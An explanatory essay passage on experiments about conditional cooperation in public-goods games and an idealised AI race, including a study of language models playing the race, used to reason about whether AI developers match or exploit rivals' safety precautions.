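Contributing to a public good resembles taking precautions against a shared risk, because one person gives something up and everyone benefits. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Students could keep each token or contribute it, and each contributed token gave every member of the group 0.4 tokens. If all four contributed everything, each ended up with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributed.

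A student still lost 0.6 tokens on each token contributed, whatever the others did. A selfish student would therefore contribute nothing, even with generous partners. In the terms used earlier, contributions in this game are neither complements nor substitutes. If people match each other anyway, they have a motive that the race models leave out, such as a sense of fairness.

To isolate that motive, Fischbacher and colleagues had everyone play only once, so nobody could contribute in the hope of encouraging others to contribute later. Each student first chose a single contribution. They then filled in a table with how much they would contribute for each average the other three might contribute, from 0 to 20 tokens.

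A die then picked one student in each group whose table would count. For the other three, the single contribution counted. If those three had contributed 4, 6 and 8 tokens, their average was 6, and the fourth student contributed the amount in their table for 6. Any entry could cost a student real money, so the students had a reason to take every entry seriously.

Half of the students (22 of 44) were conditional cooperators, who contributed more when the others did. Another 13, or about 30%, were free-riders, who contributed nothing whatever the others gave. Six students matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. A developer with this pattern would match a moderately cautious rival but cut back on safety if the rival were very careful. The remaining three students fitted none of these types.

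Only four of the conditional cooperators matched the others' average exactly. Most of the rest gave less than that average, and about 12% of all entries by conditional cooperators were above it.

Later studies mostly support these findings. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled more than 7,000 individual observations from 17 replications. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern, free-riding was frequent, and very few people gave a fixed positive amount whatever the others did. *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists a Russian study that found a similar share of conditional cooperators but a different mix of the other types.

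Some of this matching may be a habit from everyday life or a misunderstanding of the game. The Zurich students had to answer ten questions about the payoffs correctly before they could play, which makes misunderstanding less likely but doesn't rule out habit.

### Why cooperation decays

When people play a public-goods game repeatedly, their contributions usually fall. Fischbacher and Gächter looked for the reason in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (2009), the preprint of an article published in 2010. Their 140 participants filled in contribution tables and played ten ordinary rounds, with new groups each time. In every round, they estimated how much the others would contribute.

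According to the tables, 55% of participants were conditional cooperators and 23% were free-riders. Average contributions started at about 8 of the 20 tokens and fell by about 0.64 tokens per round. Participants' estimates of each other's contributions also fell, but their own contributions were nearly always lower than those estimates.

Contributions might have fallen because people became more pessimistic about each other from round to round, or because they gave slightly less than they expected others to give. Fischbacher and Gächter used simulations to separate the two explanations. The simulated players formed expectations as the participants had, by averaging what they had expected last time with what they had then seen. Contributions stayed level when these players matched their expectations exactly, but fell when they followed the participants' actual tables.

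A small shortfall is enough to cause this. Suppose everyone expects the others to repeat their last contribution and gives 90% of that amount. Contributions that start at 10 tokens fall to 9, then 8.1, and reach 3.9 by the tenth round, even though nobody is a free-rider. In a group of three exact matchers and one free-rider, each matcher sees the others give on average only two-thirds of what they gave, so the matchers drop from 10 tokens to 2 by the fifth round.

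Fischbacher and Gächter also cite an experiment by the economist James Andreoni in which cooperation resumed after a restart. People who had simply learned that free-riding pays would have had no reason to start contributing again.

Two developers' safety levels could fall in the same way if each developer took slightly less care than it saw the other taking. This might happen even without any selfish bias. If each wanted to match the other exactly but could see only 90% of the other's precautions, their safety levels would follow the same downward path as the contributions in the example. In that case, disclosing more of their precautions would slow the decline.

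The decline might also stop sooner among developers than among students. However far contributions fell, students still got back less from each contribution than they put in. A developer that keeps cutting its precautions will probably reach a point where further cuts endanger it too much to be worthwhile, as in the earlier product and additive examples.

### When someone goes first

*Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods*, an experiment on pairs of people by Simon Gächter, Daniele Nosenzo, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton, confirmed Varian's prediction that people give less in total when they contribute one after another. But going first was less of an advantage than in theory. When the first person gave little, the second sometimes gave less than would have been best for themselves, apparently to punish the first. First movers therefore gave more than the theory implies.

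The earlier additive example shows how little this punishment can hurt the developer that inflicts it. The first developer commits to a safety level of 0.2, expecting its rival to respond with 0.4. If the rival chooses 0.3 instead, it loses only 0.01, but the first developer loses 0.045 and ends up worse off than if both had chosen at the same time. A developer that expected to be punished would therefore not try to leave most of the safety work to its rival.

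With a shared risk, however, the punishment also harms everyone else. In this example it raises the chance of disaster from 8% to 12.5%.

A participant who gives first gains only if the others respond by giving enough to cover the cost. Fischbacher and Gächter estimate that the average participant gave about 0.43 tokens more for each extra token that the others gave on average. Suppose one member of a group of four gives first and the other three respond at this rate. If the leader gives an extra token, the followers give about 1.3 more in total, and the leader gets back 0.4 × 2.3, or about 0.9 tokens, which is a slight loss. If each follower matched the extra token, the leader would get back 1.6 tokens and come out ahead.

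In *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games* (2007), Jan Potters, Martin Sefton and Lise Vesterlund tested a different reason to follow a leader. Some of their leaders knew how much contributions were worth while their followers did not, as in Hermalin's theory of leadership. Letting these leaders go first raised contributions and earnings, but going first made no difference when everyone knew the value.

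This suggests that a developer's example may work best when rivals learn something new about the danger from it. If the developers already agree about the danger, only fairness gives rivals a reason to follow the example, and the contribution tables show that fairness usually leads people to match others' contributions only in part.

### A race between two people

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and paired them as rival companies competing for "technological supremacy". Their main analysis covers 338 participants.

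In each round, both players chose at the same time whether to work safely or unsafely. Safe work moved a company forward by 1 step and unsafe work by 1.5. Unsafe work also earned more points in that round, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival worked safely and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival worked unsafely. When the race ended, the company that was ahead won 100 points, worth £2. If the two were level, they split the prize.

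A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had worked unsafely, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. After each round, the players saw each other's choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

The rules give a player a strong reason to exploit a careful rival, but also give the rival a way to prevent it. In a race of nine rounds with a maximum risk of 90%, each player gets 59 points if both always work safely. If one player works unsafely in the first round only and the other stays safe throughout, the first wins by half a step. It runs a 10% risk of a setback and expects about 99 points. But if the other sees the unsafe choice and copies it in round two, they finish level and the first player expects only 54 points, fewer than if both had always worked safely.

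### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported none of them. They expected people to work more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found practically no difference. They also expected a person's general willingness to take risks to matter, but participants' choices among six gambles before the race didn't predict how often they worked unsafely.

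The researchers added the 10% version after seeing that many participants began unsafely and then responded to their rivals. The table shows how often participants worked unsafely from the second round on.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

People therefore took somewhat more risk when the maximum was very low. (One figure caption in the paper mistakenly reverses this result.) But the three versions ran at different times and drew on different populations. South Africans made up 69% of the participants in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version. After adjusting for nationality, age and other characteristics, the researchers found no clear difference between the versions.

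The high rate of unsafe work at a maximum risk of 90% is striking because two players who always worked safely would have earned 59 points each on average, compared with about 7 each if both had always worked unsafely.

The researchers then ran exploratory analyses, which they hadn't planned in advance, so chance findings are more likely. The clearest pattern was that people were more likely to work unsafely after their rival had done so. The coefficient was 0.64, which means the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.9 times as high after the rival made an unsafe choice as after a safe one. A player who worked unsafely half the time after a rival's safe choice would do so about 65% of the time after an unsafe one.

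Those figures apply to a player whose own last choice was safe. If that choice was unsafe too, the estimated odds were about 2.8 times as high, although the evidence for this extra effect is weaker.

The same pattern means that players answered caution with caution more often than they exploited it. If most had used a rival's safe choice to get ahead, unsafe work would have been more common after safe choices. Still, many people worked unsafely whatever their rival did. The full statistical model explained little of the variation from round to round.

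The link also depends on the statistical model used. The researchers had registered a different model, which allows some pairs to be more unsafe than others throughout the race. In that model the coefficient falls from 0.64 to 0.28, with a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent response may therefore reflect differences between pairs. But two players who keep provoking each other also look like an unusually unsafe pair, so the registered model may treat some real responses as differences between pairs.

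### Did falling behind make players less careful?

The paper's title suggests that a player's position in the race affected their choices, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that players responded to a rival's last choice. When both players had worked safely in the previous round, being one step further ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in a model that left out each player's first-round choice.

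The relationship also changes with a player's own last choice. By the same model's estimates, a player who had just worked unsafely was slightly more likely to do so again when further ahead. This might be because unsafe work moves a player forward faster, so people inclined to take risks tend to end up in the lead. That would make leaders look reckless even if being ahead made people more careful.

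The rules may also explain why players who were behind worked unsafely. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could work unsafely and collect the higher payment in each round without risking anything. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that people feared falling behind, but some may simply have noticed that unsafe work carried no risk for losers. In a real race, by contrast, a developer that fell behind would still suffer from a disaster that harmed everyone.

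### What the race experiment leaves out

A setback in the experiment harmed only the player who had taken the risk, so players could not free-ride on a rival's caution. The experiment can therefore help to distinguish matching a rival's caution from exploiting it, but it doesn't test whether people would become less careful because a rival had made the world safer.

Every player could see the rival's choices, so there is no comparison group that couldn't. People responded to what they saw, but hiding the choices might have made them less careful or more careful. They might have assumed the worst about their rival and worked unsafely from the start, or they might have retaliated less often.

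Even if the choices were removed from the screen, players could infer them from a rival's progress, just as they could from speed in the evolutionary model. An experiment on visible safety would therefore also need to hide progress or make it partly random. It could then show safety and progress separately, and make the setback harm both players.

Even the link between one player's choice and the other's next choice isn't clearly causal. Each choice depended on everything that had happened before, and an unsafe choice changed the race as well as sending a message. A player who responded unsafely might have wanted to punish the rival, catch up, or both. Having a computer choose one side's moves at random would help to separate these possibilities.

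### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven large language models play this race against copies of themselves. The paper compares the models with the people in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, who are among its co-authors.

The models differed from each other far more than their average differed from people. The table shows how often each worked unsafely in the first five rounds. The last column comes from a separate statistical analysis that predicted each player's next choice, and shows how much of the prediction relied on the rival's last choice. The other inputs were the player's own last choice, the gap between player and rival, the maximum risk and the round number.

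| Player | Unsafe choices, rounds 1 to 5 | Weight of the rival's last choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% (unreliable) |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% | 34% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano worked unsafely about as often as people did, but its rival's last choice did little to help predict its next choice. Claude Sonnet 5 was much more careful than people, yet its rival's last choice helped predict its behaviour about as much as it did for people. So a model can be careful without responding much to a rival, and two populations with the same average rate of unsafe work can differ greatly in how their members respond to rivals.

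The figure for Claude Opus 5 is misleading. The model almost always worked unsafely when the maximum risk was lowest and almost never when it was highest. Its rival was a copy of itself and did the same, so the rival's last choice mostly indicated which version of the game they were playing. The weights for the other models also need care because they measure how useful a fact is for prediction, not whether the player copied its rival or did the opposite.

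People varied more as individuals than most of the models did. When Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of every race into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven. GPT-5-nano followed three of them 95% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 always followed one of two, each of which began with both players working safely.

The models also responded differently to risk. Over whole races, Gemini-3-Flash worked unsafely every time when the maximum risk was 10% and 54% of the time when it was 90%. GPT-5-nano worked unsafely between 12% and 15% of the time at all three risk levels.

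Instructions made a much bigger difference. Pham and colleagues gave some models one of six descriptions of their company's executive, ranging from cautious to fond of taking risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the least raised unsafe work by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's willingness to take risks in the gambles had almost no connection with their unsafe work in the race. The gambles recorded a preference people already had, while the descriptions told models what role to play, so the two measures aren't equivalent.

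It's also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail only for another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but worked out how a move had changed the race only 22% of the time. Its rate of unsafe work also ranged from 0% to about 33%, depending on the story used to present the same game.

Pham and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to the models and prompts they tested. Their results give no reason to use language models as stand-ins for people in experiments on visible safety. But they suggest that if developers let AI agents decide how to respond to a rival, the choice of model and its instructions could matter more than the rival's behaviour.

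### From individuals to companies and states

In all of these experiments, people decided as individuals, whereas companies and governments decide in groups. In *Beyond the Group Mind* (2003), Tim Wildschut and colleagues reviewed 130 comparisons between groups and individuals in situations like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Groups generally competed harder against each other than individuals did. Wildschut and colleagues attribute this to greater greed and a greater fear that other groups will take advantage of them.

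Visible safety would help with fear but not with greed. A developer that can see its rival taking care has less reason to fear that the rival is cutting corners. But a greedy developer can learn from the same information that its rival is slow and may be easy to overtake. If groups are greedier than individuals, companies may match each other less often than people did in the race experiment.

Other differences could make companies more cooperative than the participants. Fischbacher and Gächter reshuffled their groups after every round, so nobody could build a relationship. The leading AI developers are few, know each other and expect to meet again, which gives each more reason to care how its rivals will respond. The paired players in the race experiment did meet repeatedly, but usually for only about nine or ten rounds.

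The stakes differ even more. The race experiment's prize was worth £2, and a setback cost a player a few pounds at most. Fear of a real catastrophe might make people much more careful, but a prize worth billions, or a lasting military advantage, might tempt them much more strongly to take risks. An experiment can't reproduce either, so it can't show which effect would be stronger.

The participants could also see on the screen whether a choice was safe. A developer, however, has to judge whether its rival is being careful, and if it wants an excuse to speed up, it can always decide that the rival isn't.
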